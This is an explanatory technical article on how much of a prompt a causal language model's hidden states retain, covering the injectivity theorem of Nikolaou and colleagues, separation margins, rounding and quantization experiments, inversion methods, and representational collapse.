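# How much of its input a causal language model's hidden states retain, and how this is measured

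## Hidden states and the different meanings of retaining an input

A causal language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next piece of a text is. To do this, it turns the text into vectors (long lists of numbers) called hidden states. Nobody can read the text by looking at these numbers. Whether it can still be recovered from them alone matters for privacy, because a service that caches or transmits hidden states may be handling its users' words in another form. It also matters for engineering, because one vector that stands for a thousand words takes much less computation to process than the words themselves.

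Published answers differ widely on how much of the input hidden states retain. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, and they therefore call the states lossless. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) concludes that causal models retain "not very much" input information. Badger trained a decoder network to rebuild 512-token texts from a single hidden state, and it placed only about one token in twenty correctly. The two results are compatible because they concern different properties of the states.

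### One sentence through a model

A causal language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025), an account of a teaching module, gives the example of "What is AI?", which becomes the four tokens "What", "is", "AI" and "?". According to *transformers explained again*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an algorithm builds the vocabulary by starting with 256 single characters and repeatedly adding the most common character string in the training data that the list still lacks, until the list reaches a preset size. The first string it adds is a space followed by a "t". GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

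Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is its row in a table of learned numbers. In GPT-2 Large, which has about 774 million parameters, each row has 1,280 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector to the embedding to mark the token's position. The sentence is then represented by four vectors of 1,280 numbers each, and it remains four vectors through every layer.

A stack of layers then revises these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding two updates to the vector at each position. An attention block computes the first update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. After the model adds this update, a feedforward block computes the second from the new vector at that position alone. The vector at one position after a layer is a hidden state.

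Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. To update a position, a head computes a query vector at that position, and a key vector and a value vector at every position up to and including it. The head takes the dot product of the query and each key to get a score, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Later positions get a score of minus infinity, and so a weight of zero. The model is called "causal" because no information flows from a later token to an earlier one.

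So at every layer the state at "What" depends on "What" alone, the state at "is" depends on "What is", and only the state at the question mark, the last-token state, can draw on all four tokens. To predict the fifth token, the model multiplies the top layer's last-token state by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 50,257 tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of how models answer yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, examines the last-token state for this reason. Nikolaou and colleagues do too, noting that the earlier states affect the prediction only by shaping the last one.

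The last-token state has 1,280 numbers whether the input is four tokens long or four hundred. The per-position states, meaning the states at all positions of one layer, grow with the input. They have 5,120 numbers for the four-token input "What is AI?" and 512,000 for an input of four hundred tokens.

### Why the last state need not hold everything

The model predicts the next token from the last-token state only, so that state has to contain whatever bears on the next token, but not the whole input. Suppose the next token is "It". The model appends that token and computes a fifth vector at every layer, where attention can again draw on the states at "What", "is", "AI" and the question mark. A detail that didn't help predict token five, and is missing from the state that predicted it, can therefore still be used to predict token fifty.

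In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) compare how well strings are copied by transformers (the attention-based design behind GPT-2 and most language models since) and by models that carry one fixed-size state from token to token. They construct a two-layer transformer that finds where the last few tokens occurred earlier and outputs the token that came next, so no single vector has to hold the whole string. A fixed-state model can't look back at earlier positions, so it must fit the whole string in its state. For random strings of L tokens from an alphabet of D, they prove that a model whose state has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits makes errors on more than half the strings. In their experiments, transformers also needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state models to learn the task.

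Badger argues that a model can reach a low training loss without storing its whole input in one state, because predicting one token normally takes only a handful of the earlier ones. A model could still keep more than training requires, and only measurement can settle whether it does.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how a prompt's effect on the hidden states changes as more text follows it. The study took pairs of prompts, some differing in one word and some unrelated, put the same human-written continuation after both, and compared the hidden states along it. Because the continuations were identical, any difference between the states had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At ten times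 the distance, about 20% to 28% of the difference is left. In untrained networks of the same architecture, it shrank more slowly, with α between about 0.2 and 0.5. The whole prompt remained available to attention throughout, so Xiang distinguishes the memory inside the current state from the record in the text, which anyone can consult. A power law never reaches zero at a finite distance, so the states can keep getting closer in this way and still all be different.

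### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

The entropy H(X) of a random token X measures the uncertainty about which token it is. It is the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of token x. Suppose the whole text is one token, drawn from four equally likely ones. With logarithms to base 2, its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the token.

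Now suppose a toy model assigns the four tokens the one-number states 0.10, 0.11, 0.90 and 0.91. The mutual information between token and state is the entropy of the token minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows the state Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Someone who sees the full number knows the token, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2 bits. Someone who sees only the first decimal place can narrow the choice to two tokens. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so that digit shares only 1 bit of information with the token.

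Cross-entropy measures how well a decoder predicts the input token. It is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the decoder assigned to the correct token. A decoder that receives only the first decimal place and assigns equal probability to the two tokens in the right pair scores 1 bit, the best possible score with that digit. A poorly trained decoder might assign 3/8 to each token in the right pair and 1/8 to each of the others, which gives a score of −log₂(3/8), or about 1.415 bits. This score suggests that the state removes 0.585 bits of uncertainty, although a decoder could remove 2 bits by using the full state.

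The loss of a decoder trained to recover the input from a hidden state gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two, but no upper bound. This is because the decoder's cross-entropy, averaged over the true distribution, cannot fall below the entropy of the input given the state. When a decoder fails, the information may be missing from the state, or it may be there in a form the decoder could not use.

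Machine-learning papers mostly use natural logarithms, which give values in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, so the 2 bits in the example are 1.386 nats. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats per token, or 15.6 bits.

### Four questions about retained input

The four toy states all differ, so the map from tokens to states is injective, meaning that it never sends two inputs to exactly the same state (a collision). The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues is about this property, for the last-token states of all prompts up to the model's maximum length. If every prompt has a distinct state, the state determines the prompt. The mutual information between them then equals the prompt's entropy, and "lossless" is accurate in that sense. This is true however small the differences are, even if the toy states differed only in the tenth decimal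 place.

The distance between hidden states matters when someone rounds the states, compresses them or adds noise. The smallest distance between any two states in a set is the separation margin, which is 0.01 in the toy example. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) proves that disturbing the states by less than half the margin, here 0.005, cannot make two inputs indistinguishable. The fading that Xiang measured is a change in the distance between states.

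Someone who has the states at every position can recover the text one token at a time, because with causal attention each state adds only one unknown token to the prefix already recovered. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, tries candidates for the first token until the computed state matches the observed one, fixes that token, and moves to the second. For the four-token text "What is AI?", this takes at most 4 × 50,257 = 201,028 trials, while a blind search would have to cover about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ possible texts. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) apply a different search method to GPT-2's last-layer states and conclude that the states are as sensitive as the original text.

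Nikolaou and colleagues say that the exact input can in principle be recovered from the final state alone, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) distinguish this injectivity result from their own question, which is how much of the input a single last-token state retains. Their trained decoder recovers roughly half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages.

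Badger's "not very much" also concerns the question about one state. Badger accepts that the states are distinct, writing that language models are all invertible over a finite collection of texts. The paper's stricter standard is that someone can find the inverse with feasible effort, which Badger sets at around 96 hours on a V100, an older Nvidia chip, while conceding that feasibility is "in the eye of the beholder". Such a conclusion depends on the decoder and the compute budget. A better decoder could overturn it, but not a proof that the states are distinct.

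The different meanings of retaining an input are easy to confuse. SIPIT rebuilds a prompt from the hidden states at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues do not claim that the prompt can be recovered efficiently from the last state alone. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) nevertheless defines the hidden state as the last-token vector, describes SIPIT as rebuilding the prompt from that vector, and calls a stored state a "functionally lossless" copy of the user's input. In Bell's main experiments, the attacker has an easier task, which is to use one noisy state to pick the matching text from a set of candidates. The attacker can do this as long as the states lie far enough apart.

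### Input in the states, training data in the weights

All four questions are about the text a model is currently processing. What a model retains from its training data is a separate subject, although people use "memory" and "retain" for both. Jelassi and colleagues distinguish memory stored in parameters, which do not depend on the input, from memory stored in activations, which do depend on it and include the hidden states.

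Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, study a model's parameters. They start from the same formula for mutual information, with the training data as X and the trained model in place of the state, and estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-2 Large could hold about 2.8 billion bits about its training data. Those bits are the same whether the input is "What is AI?" or a novel, so the estimate doesn't measure how much of either input a hidden state retains.

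The distinction also matters legally. In 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning applies only to the parameters, not to the hidden states a model computes from a user's prompt.

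## Whether different prompts always give different hidden states

Several parts of a transformer can produce the same output from different inputs. GPT-2, for example, applies layer normalization (LayerNorm) before each attention and feedforward block. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) produce the same output. Some prompts might therefore end in the same state after dozens of such steps.

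A model can receive only finitely many prompts. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which with its vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts. For each prompt, the last token's hidden state in the top layer is a point in a continuous space. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random initial weights, no two prompts give the same point. An earlier result that they cite, by Sutter and colleagues, applied only before training and guaranteed different states only at the position where two prompts' tokens differ, so the states at the last position could still have been the same.

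### Why a collision takes an exact coincidence

A toy model with one-number states shows the idea. Let the state of a two-token prompt be the last token's embedding plus w times the first token's embedding, where w stands in for attention. The states of "red car" and "blue car" then differ by w(e_red − e_blue), and the squared distance between them is

h = w² (e_red − e_blue)²

This is zero only if w = 0, so that the model ignores the first token, or if e_red = e_blue, so that the two colours have the same embedding. In the three-dimensional space of values for w, e_red and e_blue, each condition describes a plane. A plane has no volume (it has "measure zero"), so three numbers drawn at random from a bell curve have probability zero of landing on either plane.

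Because h is too complicated in a real transformer to find its zeros directly, the proof relies on a property called real-analyticity, which means that the function equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and the exponential function have this property, and sums, products, compositions and quotients with a nonzero denominator preserve it. A transformer is built from these functions and operations. LayerNorm qualifies because it adds a small positive constant ε before taking a square root and dividing, so it never divides by zero. To avoid the minus infinity in the causal mask, Nikolaou and colleagues replace the mask with an equivalent operation, which multiplies the exponentiated scores of later positions by zero and divides the rest by their sum.

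For any two prompts, h is therefore a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. If such a function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. (The activation function ReLU lacks this property, since it is zero for all negative inputs but rises for positive ones.) So either the two prompts share a state under every possible setting of the parameters, or the settings under which they share one have measure zero.

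The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing a single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last-token states. This is easy if the prompts differ in length or in their last token. With all the layers' parameters set to zero, each layer passes its input on unchanged, so the last-token state is the token's embedding plus its position vector. The embeddings and position vectors can then be chosen so that this sum differs between the two prompts.

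The harder case is a pair like "red car" and "blue car", which have the same length and the same last token. Here the construction uses one attention head in the first layer and switches everything else off:

1. It takes three perpendicular vectors e, p and q. The embeddings of "red" and "car" are e, and that of "blue" is zero. The first position gets the vector p and the last position gets q.
2. The head's key responds only to p, so the last position can single out the first. Scaling up the score makes the head put nearly all its attention there.
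3. The head's value measures how much of e it finds at the position it attends to. It finds some for "red" and none for "blue", so the last-token states differ.

The three vectors must also be perpendicular to the vector (1, 1, …, 1), because LayerNorm removes that direction when it subtracts the mean. This takes four dimensions, so the theorem requires a width of at least four.

As printed, the construction misses one case. For "red car" and "car car", it would give both first tokens the embedding e, so the states would not differ. Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes this, because "car" then gets e and "red" gets zero.

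Any two different prompts thus have probability zero of giving the same hidden state in a randomly initialised model. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, these probabilities add up to zero, so the probability that at least one pair gives the same hidden state is also zero.

### Why training does not create collisions

Training changes the parameters, and could in principle move them into a set that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. Suppose a model has one parameter x and the loss x²/2. The gradient is x, so a gradient descent step of size η moves x to (1 − η)x. With η = 1, every starting value moves to exactly zero, a value that random initialisation had zero probability of choosing. With η = 0.1, an interval of starting values shrinks by a tenth but remains an interval, so the probability of hitting any particular point is still zero.

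Nikolaou and colleagues show that steps on a transformer are like the second kind. How much a step stretches or shrinks volume near a given setting depends on the determinant of the matrix I − η∇²L, where ∇²L contains the second derivatives of the training loss. Volume collapses only where this determinant is zero. The determinant is again a real-analytic function of the parameters, so one setting at which it is not zero suffices. With all parameters at zero, it equals

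(1 − η²‖u‖²)^d

where d is the model's width and u is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct next-token distribution. The length of u is always below one, so for step sizes between 0 and 1 the determinant is positive.

Each training step is therefore locally invertible outside a set of measure zero, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into the collision set. The same argument applies to each successive step, even if an adversary picks the training examples.

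However, it applies only to finitely many steps. In the example with η = 0.1, x never reaches zero but gets arbitrarily close. If training shrank w in the toy model this way, "red car" and "blue car" would have different states at every step, but the difference would soon be too small to be useful in practice.

### What the theorem assumes

The assumptions enter the proof at different points, and they fit current practice unequally well.

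| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Whether it holds in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finite vocabulary and context length | Leaves finitely many pairs of prompts | Yes |
| Real-analytic activation functions, and ε > 0 in LayerNorm | Makes h real-analytic | Yes for GELU and SiLU, no for ReLU |
| Width of at least four, and an attention head in every layer | Lets the construction separate any two prompts | Yes |
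| A learned vector for each absolute position | Separates prompts of different length | Yes for GPT-2, no for many newer models |
| Initial parameters drawn from a distribution with a density | Avoids sets of measure zero | Yes for the main weights, usually not for all parameters |
| Finitely many gradient descent steps of size between 0 and 1 | Keeps the density during training | Step sizes yes, but most large models use other optimisers |
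| Exact real numbers | Makes all the calculus valid | No, since computers round |

Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-1, and found that all the functions are real-analytic.

The theorem assumes that the joint distribution of the initial parameters has a density. Implementations usually violate this assumption by starting biases at exactly zero and LayerNorm's scaling factors at exactly one. The part of the proof about training then doesn't apply as written, so the theorem doesn't cover these models. This gap looks repairable, because two prompts could still share a hidden state only through an exact coincidence among the randomly initialized weights.

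The assumption about positions matters more. Llama, Mistral and Gemma 3 use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position but leave the values unchanged. In the prompt "A A", where A is a single token, both positions start with the same vector, so they have the same value in every attention head. Each head outputs a weighted average of the values, and any weighted average of two equal values is that same value, which is also what the head outputs for the prompt "A". The feedforward block applies the same function at each position, so the two positions still match after the first layer, and likewise after every later layer. The prompts "A" and "A A" therefore have exactly the same last-token state under every setting of the parameters.

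Many models put a start-of-text marker before every prompt, which removes the exception because the share of attention that goes to the marker depends on how many A's follow it. Without a marker, a purely rotary model is not injective on the set of all prompts, though this hardly matters for typical use because ordinary texts don't consist of one repeated token.

One can also build collisions by hand in models that meet the assumptions. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, prompts that differ only by swapping one for the other collide. If two position vectors are equal and the other weights are tuned to suppress all remaining signals about position, prompts that differ only at those positions can also collide. Random initialization followed by ordinary training produces either case with probability zero.

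### Every layer, and other optimisers

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Mikael von Strauss extends the theorem to the last-token state in each layer. For each layer, either no setting of the parameters makes the map from prompts to states injective, or almost all settings do. No setting works for the vector at the last position before the first layer, because it depends only on the last token and its position, so "red car" and "blue car" always give the same vector.

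One injective parameter setting is enough to show that a layer belongs to the other group. The settings without collisions then form an open set, meaning that a collision-free model stays collision-free after any sufficiently small change to its parameters. The set is also dense, meaning that an arbitrarily small change can remove all of a model's collisions. If every layer has an injective setting, almost all settings make every layer injective at once.

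Von Strauss also replaces the assumption of gradient descent with a more general condition on the update rule. For any set of measure zero, the parameters that the rule sends into that set must also have measure zero. This condition allows random choices of training examples, injected noise and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

Most large language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Von Strauss argues in a remark that one can treat these averages as additional parameters, and that the condition then typically holds. The remark makes this plausible but doesn't prove it for Adam, which starts its averages at exactly zero, where they have no density. The paper excludes clipping (capping large gradients or weights), hard projections of the parameters and low-precision updates. Large training runs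 commonly clip gradients and use low-precision arithmetic, so no existing proof covers how the best-known models were trained.

### Searching for collisions

Even where the theorem applies, it gives a probability over random initial weights and doesn't prove that any particular trained model is free of collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions directly. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text (C4 and The Pile) and Python code from GitHub. They then compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs in total. They tested several sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, as well as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories-33M.

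They counted two states as colliding if every coordinate agreed within a small tolerance, because computers store numbers with limited precision. They found no collision in any model or layer. Von Strauss also found none among the states that Llama 3 and Qwen models produced for 100,000 film reviews and web texts, before applying any extra rounding.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether hidden states merge when prompts call for the same continuation, which could happen because the last-token state only has to predict the next token. They took 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia and followed each with an instruction to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" every time, but the states still differed in all three models they tested.

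Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions starting from the 10 prompts whose states lay closest together. They appended every token in the vocabulary to each prompt and compared the resulting states, again finding no collision. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. This figure matches Gemma 3 1B, whose vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34 billion pairs for each of the 10 prompts. For GPT-2 Small, the other model in this search, the same procedure gives only about 12.6 billion in total.

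This search is a weaker test than its size suggests. The prompts in each pair differ only in their last token, and the embedding of that token feeds directly into the state being compared. This was also the easy case in the proof. A model that lost information about its input would probably lose a word from several hundred tokens back. Only the smaller of the two searches, over 100,000 prompts, compares texts that differ that far back, and most of its pairs are unrelated texts that differ nearly everywhere. Long prompts that differ in only one early word would be a harder test.

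The searches also cover almost none of the possible prompts. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, which make 3.2 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Five billion comparisons cover less than one in 600 million of those pairs, and prompts can be up to 1,024 tokens long. Von Strauss likewise says that the 100,000 texts in that study support injectivity on the full set of prompts but do not prove it. The searches do show that accidental collisions between ordinary texts are very rare, if they occur at all, but any broader claim of injectivity depends on the theorem.

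### Why mutual information cannot rank models

When a model is injective, the mutual information between a prompt X and its state Y is the prompt's whole entropy:

I(X; Y) = H(X)

The right-hand side depends only on how the prompts are chosen, not on the model. If there are 1,024 equally likely prompts, the mutual information is 10 bits for GPT-2, for a model a thousand times larger, and for an untrained network with random weights. It is also the same in every injective layer.

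Even a single number computed from the state can have the full mutual information with the prompt. For example, the dot product of the state with a random vector is different for every prompt with probability one, by the same reasoning as in the toy model. Mutual information is therefore the same for this one number as for all 1,280 numbers in the state, so it doesn't show which model keeps more of its input.

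Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the constant value challenges the view, associated with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, that deep networks learn by compressing away information about the input layer by layer. The constant value does rule out a loss of exact mutual information. But the theorem is compatible with compression in a looser, more practical sense, because the value would stay constant even if a layer shrank the difference between two prompts to the thirtieth decimal place, where no later layer could use it.

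### Whether "lossless" is the right word

Badger distinguishes three possible meanings of "invertible" as applied to a model. The strictest is that the model is a bijection, so every possible output vector comes from exactly one input. Transformers are not bijections, because operations such as LayerNorm can map different vectors to the same one and many possible output vectors correspond to no input.

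A weaker definition requires only that different inputs in a finite collection give different outputs. Badger accepts that practically all models in use meet this definition, partly because their outputs have so many dimensions. Nikolaou and colleagues prove this weaker property.

Badger's own standard concerns feasible effort, and its limit of 96 hours on a V100 allows at most about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Running GPT-2 Large on one token takes roughly 1.5 billion operations, so the limit leaves enough time to try every two-token prompt and compare the resulting states with a given one. Trying every three-token prompt would take more than a thousand times as many operations as the limit allows. Blind search therefore makes the last-token state of GPT-2 Large invertible in Badger's sense for two-token prompts but not for three-token prompts, although the theorem applies equally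 to both. Better methods exist, and how long a prompt they can recover within the limit has to be tested by experiment.

A memory can uniquely identify its input even when the input is hard to reconstruct from it. For example, the product of two primes determines the primes, because prime factorisation is unique, but recovering two very large primes from their product is vastly harder than multiplying them. In one place, Badger treats a memory that uniquely identifies its input as equivalent to one from which the input can be reconstructed, which would mean that every injective model has a perfect memory.

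The abstract of Nikolaou and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper still called language models "injective and therefore lossless". Under the theorem's assumptions, they are lossless in the information-theoretic sense. In ordinary use, though, a lossless format such as ZIP comes with a program that recovers the original file. SIPIT recovers the prompt from the states at all positions, so the word fits there. No program yet does this from the last-token state alone, so it would be clearer to say that this state identifies the prompt.

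Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe or an inversion method fails, it does not fail because the information is missing. This is correct for exact states, but a failure can still show that the information is hard to use, and the model's own later layers may have the same difficulty using it.

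## How far apart the hidden states of different prompts lie

The injectivity theorem rules out a distance of zero between the hidden states of two different prompts, but it sets no minimum above zero. Whether the difference survives rounding, compression or noise depends on its size.

### How much disturbance a margin allows

If F(s) is the last-token state for prompt s, the separation margin of a set of prompts is

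m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖, taken over all pairs of different prompts

Von Strauss's *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* shows that states stay distinct under any disturbance smaller than half the margin m, the smallest distance between any two states. If a disturbance moves every state by at most r, two states can each move at most r toward the other, so they remain at least m − 2r apart. This distance is positive whenever r is below m/2. The limit cannot be any higher, because moving the two closest states to their midpoint shifts each by m/2 and makes them collide.

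Rounding is one such disturbance. If the permitted values lie δ apart, rounding changes each entry of a state by at most δ/2. By Pythagoras' theorem, a state with d entries then moves by at most √d · δ/2. This is less than half the margin whenever

δ < m / √d

The states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so √d is 64. In a layer-by-layer comparison of four models, Nikolaou and colleagues report 0.620 as the smallest final-layer distance between their sampled prompts for this model. Rounding therefore can't merge any of those prompts if the step is below 0.620/64, or about 0.0097. In a separate table on quantized models, they report 1.274 for the same layer in full precision, which would allow a step of about 0.02. Both figures are minimums over samples, so adding prompts could lower them but not raise them.

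The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Two states collide after rounding only if all 4,096 pairs of entries round to the same values. If two states are 0.620 apart and the difference is spread evenly, each pair of entries differs by 0.0097. With a step of 0.097, ten times the guaranteed limit, each pair has roughly a 90% chance of rounding to the same value, so the chance that all of them do is about 0.9⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸⁷. Collisions become likely at much smaller steps if only a few entries differ, or if most entries are so small that they round to zero.

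Ordinary hardware rounds numbers more coarsely than the theorem's guarantee allows. Von Strauss ran the models in the 16-bit format bf16, which has steps of 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0156 between 2 and 4. The absence of collisions in bf16 is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### Depth, training and prompt length

Von Strauss cut the sampled texts to equal lengths of between 16 and 512 tokens and ran them through Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The study measured the distance from each prompt's hidden state to the nearest other state and reported the first percentile of these distances, so 1% of prompts have a neighbour closer than the reported figure. The first percentile is less sensitive to outliers than the minimum, but using it in the rounding condition gives only an estimate, because some states are closer together than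 that.

The distances grow with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found a minimum distance of 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. The first figure is probably so small because the last-token state still consists mostly of that token's own embedding, so prompts with the same final token lie close together. Von Strauss attributes most of the later growth to an increase in the vectors' norm (length). When divided by the average norm in each layer, the distances are roughly constant across layers. These normalized distances depend more on model family than on size, and are usually larger in Llama models than in Qwen models.

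Von Strauss followed only one model from the start of training, a small GPT-2, and its normalized margin stayed at about 0.2 throughout. A network can evidently keep texts this far apart before it has learned anything about language, so the margin is a poor measure of what training adds.

Prompt length had little effect on the normalized margins either. Nikolaou and colleagues likewise found that the minimum distance in GPT-2 Small rises with length for short prompts and then levels off.

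Von Strauss also estimated the co-Lipschitz constant, which measures how far the state moves per changed token in the worst case:

α = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / (number of positions at which s and s′ differ)

If two prompts differ at two positions and their states lie 3 apart, the ratio for that pair is 1.5. The study computed this ratio for 50,000 random pairs per layer and again took the first percentile. The estimates fell as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss concludes that long contexts make the model more contractive, meaning that the same edit moves the state less.

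The experiment gives only weak support for this conclusion. Two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the denominator is close to the prompt length. Going from 16 to 512 tokens would cut the ratio by a factor of 32 even if the distances between states stayed the same. In the GPT-2 training run, the normalized estimate was about 0.002, which is close to 1/512, the value expected for 512-token texts that differ everywhere and have states about one average norm apart. Measuring the effect of an edit requires changing a few tokens and keeping the rest. Xiang's pairs of prompts that differed in one word come closer to this, and the difference did shrink as more text followed.

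### Rounding the states and rounding the weights

To test rounding directly, von Strauss ran the models in bf16, stored the last-token states, and rounded the stored values to 8 or 4 bits. At 8 bits, no two prompts collided in any model. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Before rounding, near-collisions (states within 0.01 of each other) appeared only in the early layers. After 4-bit rounding, they appeared at every depth and became much more common in the final third of the layers.

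The crude rounding method probably caused many of these collisions. It used one step size for a whole layer, δ = 2R/(2ᵇ − 1), where b is the number of bits and R is the largest absolute value of any entry for any prompt. At 4 bits, δ is 2R/15, so every entry with an absolute value below R/15 rounds to zero. A single very large entry can therefore cause most of the others to round to zero. Von Strauss notes that clipping the range or scaling each coordinate separately could reduce the distortion, so the experiment doesn't show that 4-bit storage must make different prompts collide.

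Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the models' weights instead, and then computed new states for the same kind of prompts. They found no collisions. Their smallest final-layer distances were:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

Quantizing to 8 bits more than doubles the minimum distance in all three models, but quantizing to 4 bits does so only in Phi-4-mini. The paper claims the doubling for quantization in general. The distances are not normalized for vector length, so they could have grown simply because the vectors got longer.

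These results don't conflict with the 4-bit collisions, which come from rounding the hidden states rather than the weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different model that still computes its states on a fine grid of values, whereas rounding the states sends every point in a small region to the same value. Evidence that a model with 4-bit weights separates its prompts therefore doesn't show that 4-bit states would, which matters to anyone compressing a cache of hidden states.

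### Why long prompts must collide on real hardware

Collisions are unavoidable at any fixed precision if prompts can be long enough. Llama 3.2 1B has states of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per number, a state holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits. An arbitrary token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits to specify, so a state has enough bits to distinguish all strings of up to 1,931 tokens. There are about 45,000 times as many strings of 1,932 tokens as there are possible states, and each further token multiplies this ratio by 128,256. The model accepts prompts of well over 100,000 tokens, so on real hardware it can't be injective over all of them.

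The same count does not imply collisions in every model. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers per state, or 20,480 bits at 16 bits each, and its longest prompts take only about 15,992 bits to specify. The count also includes every possible string, and nearly all of these are gibberish. If ordinary text carries 4 bits per token, 32,768 bits would be enough to give different states to typical texts of about 8,000 tokens. A real model may use its states far less efficiently.

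In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) give a geometric version of this argument. They assume that a transformer cannot distinguish inputs closer together than some precision ε. If its input is n vectors of d numbers each, within a radius r, it can then distinguish at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dn) inputs, because balls of radius ε/2 around the distinguishable inputs don't overlap and no more than that many fit into a ball of radius r + ε/2.

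The same reasoning limits the separation margin, even in exact arithmetic. If all last-token states lie within a radius r and at least m apart, there can be at most (1 + 2r/m)^d of them. For Llama-3.1-8B and all prompts of 4,096 tokens, 1 + 2r/m must be at least 128,256, so the margin is at most about r/64,000. For prompts twice as long, it is at most about r/8,000,000,000. The margin over all prompts must therefore shrink exponentially with length. The flat curves in both studies come from samples of at most 100,000 texts, which are far too few to force states close together in a space of thousands of dimensions.

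### Prompts that end in a repeated token

Neither counting argument shows which prompts have hidden states that lie close together. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) describe one family of such prompts. They compare a prompt of n tokens with the same prompt plus another copy of its last token, and prove that the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as n grows. They call this representational collapse.

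An attention head that gives every position equal weight shows why. Let the prompt be a "0" followed by k ones, and let the head's values be 0 and 1. At the last position the head outputs k/(k + 1). With one more "1" it outputs (k + 1)/(k + 2), and the difference is

1 / ((k + 1)(k + 2))

In exact arithmetic, the two outputs differ for every k. For k = 100, they are 0.99010 and 0.99020, a difference of about 0.0001, and bf16 stores both as 253/256.

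The general proof assumes that the vectors and attention scores are bounded, and that positional information fades to zero with distance. It goes through the model layer by layer:

1. Both prompts end in the same token, so the vectors at their last positions start out equal.
2. If all scores lie between −B and B, no token can receive more than e^(2B)/n of the attention. The weight of the extra copy therefore goes to zero as the prompt grows.
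3. The extra copy also pushes every earlier token one place further from the end. For distant tokens this hardly changes the score, by assumption. For the nearest tokens it may, but their combined weight also goes to zero.
4. The attention outputs therefore approach each other. The feedforward block turns nearby inputs into nearby outputs, and the states at all earlier positions are identical in the two prompts, so the same argument applies to the next layer.

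Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary embeddings, which most current models use, may not always satisfy the assumption about positions. However, they saw the collapse in untrained one-layer models with several kinds of positional encoding, at similar lengths for each.

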